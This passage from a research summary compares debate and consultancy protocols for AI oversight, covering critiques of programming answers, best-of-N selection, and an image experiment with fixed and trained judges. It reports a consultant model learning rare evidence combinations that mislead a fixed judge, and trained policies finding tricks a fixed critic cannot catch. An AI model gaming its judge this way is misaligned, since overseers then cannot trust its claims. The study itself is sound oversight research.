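On some programming questions, stronger critiques did help, usually because they included a specific input on which the program failed. One published example shows that the judge did not always check these counterexamples. The question asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, a proposed formula gives six moves. A weak critique also gave six and left the judge 59% confident in the formula. A stronger critique gave four, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The formula was wrong, but so was the stronger critique's figure. The correct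 answer is five, since the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.

### Why an ordinary critic was enough

The comparison may understate what a stronger critic could do. The ordinary critic's effect was an average over 50 critiques of each solution, and a later analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that this averaging produced much of the benefit. A solution that holds up against many ordinary critiques is more likely to be right. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. In the DeepMind training runs, each solution faced one critique at a time, so the critic's skill may matter more there.

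The DeepMind researchers, by contrast, consider it essential to train both sides together. In their preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions the original model was already likely to write, which an ordinary critic can handle. Long training can produce tricks that the original model would almost never have used, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them.

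Best-of-N selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that works on every question. The DeepMind results suggest that such tricks are a large part of the problem. Selection is therefore useful for ruling out bad formats with little compute, but a format that passes could still fail in training.

### When the judge is trained too

The main DeepMind and Arcadia experiments did not train the judge on its mistakes. A 2026 experiment with images, modelled on the hidden-pixel game of 2018, compared fixed judges with trained ones. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. A powerful search program named what the image showed, then revealed cells to support its claim. It chose all four cells in consultancy, but in debate an opponent chose two of them to make the judge doubt the claim.

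The fixed judge had been trained on randomly chosen cells, not strategically chosen ones. The table shows how often the program's claim was right at maximum search effort. The first column comes from averaging the judge's predictions over every possible choice of four cells, without debate or consultancy. In the altered images, the researchers had removed simple statistical differences between the classes.

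| Images | Average over all cell choices | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The lone consultant's claims became less accurate the harder it searched, because it found rare combinations of cells that misled the judge. An opponent largely prevented this decline. But debate was never much better than averaging, so the opponent mainly limited the loss of accuracy and added little new information.

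The researchers then trained judges on the cells that each protocol produced, and let them see the claim. Consultancy was now 94.4% accurate on digits, and debates in which each side revealed its two cells together were 93.4% to 94.1% accurate. On altered clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% and those debates 75.4% to 76.2%. Debates were less accurate when the sides took turns revealing single cells. Adding an opponent brought no meaningful further benefit once the judge had adapted. The trained judges mostly believed the claim, but they caught false ones often enough that the program's best strategy was usually to name the right class.

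With a fixed judge, a stronger opponent made the program's claims slightly more accurate on almost all the image sets, but made the judge's own guesses from the cells less accurate. The opponent chose cells to confuse the judge, and the program responded by naming classes that were hard to attack. In debate, the same attacks that make individual verdicts worse can therefore improve the trained model's answers.

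The experiment used tiny judges and no words, so the debaters could not explain anything or reason on the judge's behalf. It also made averaging unusually effective, because a few random cells of an image usually give some information about what it shows. A few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about the plot, so a judge of text cannot as easily avoid relying on people or models to choose the evidence.
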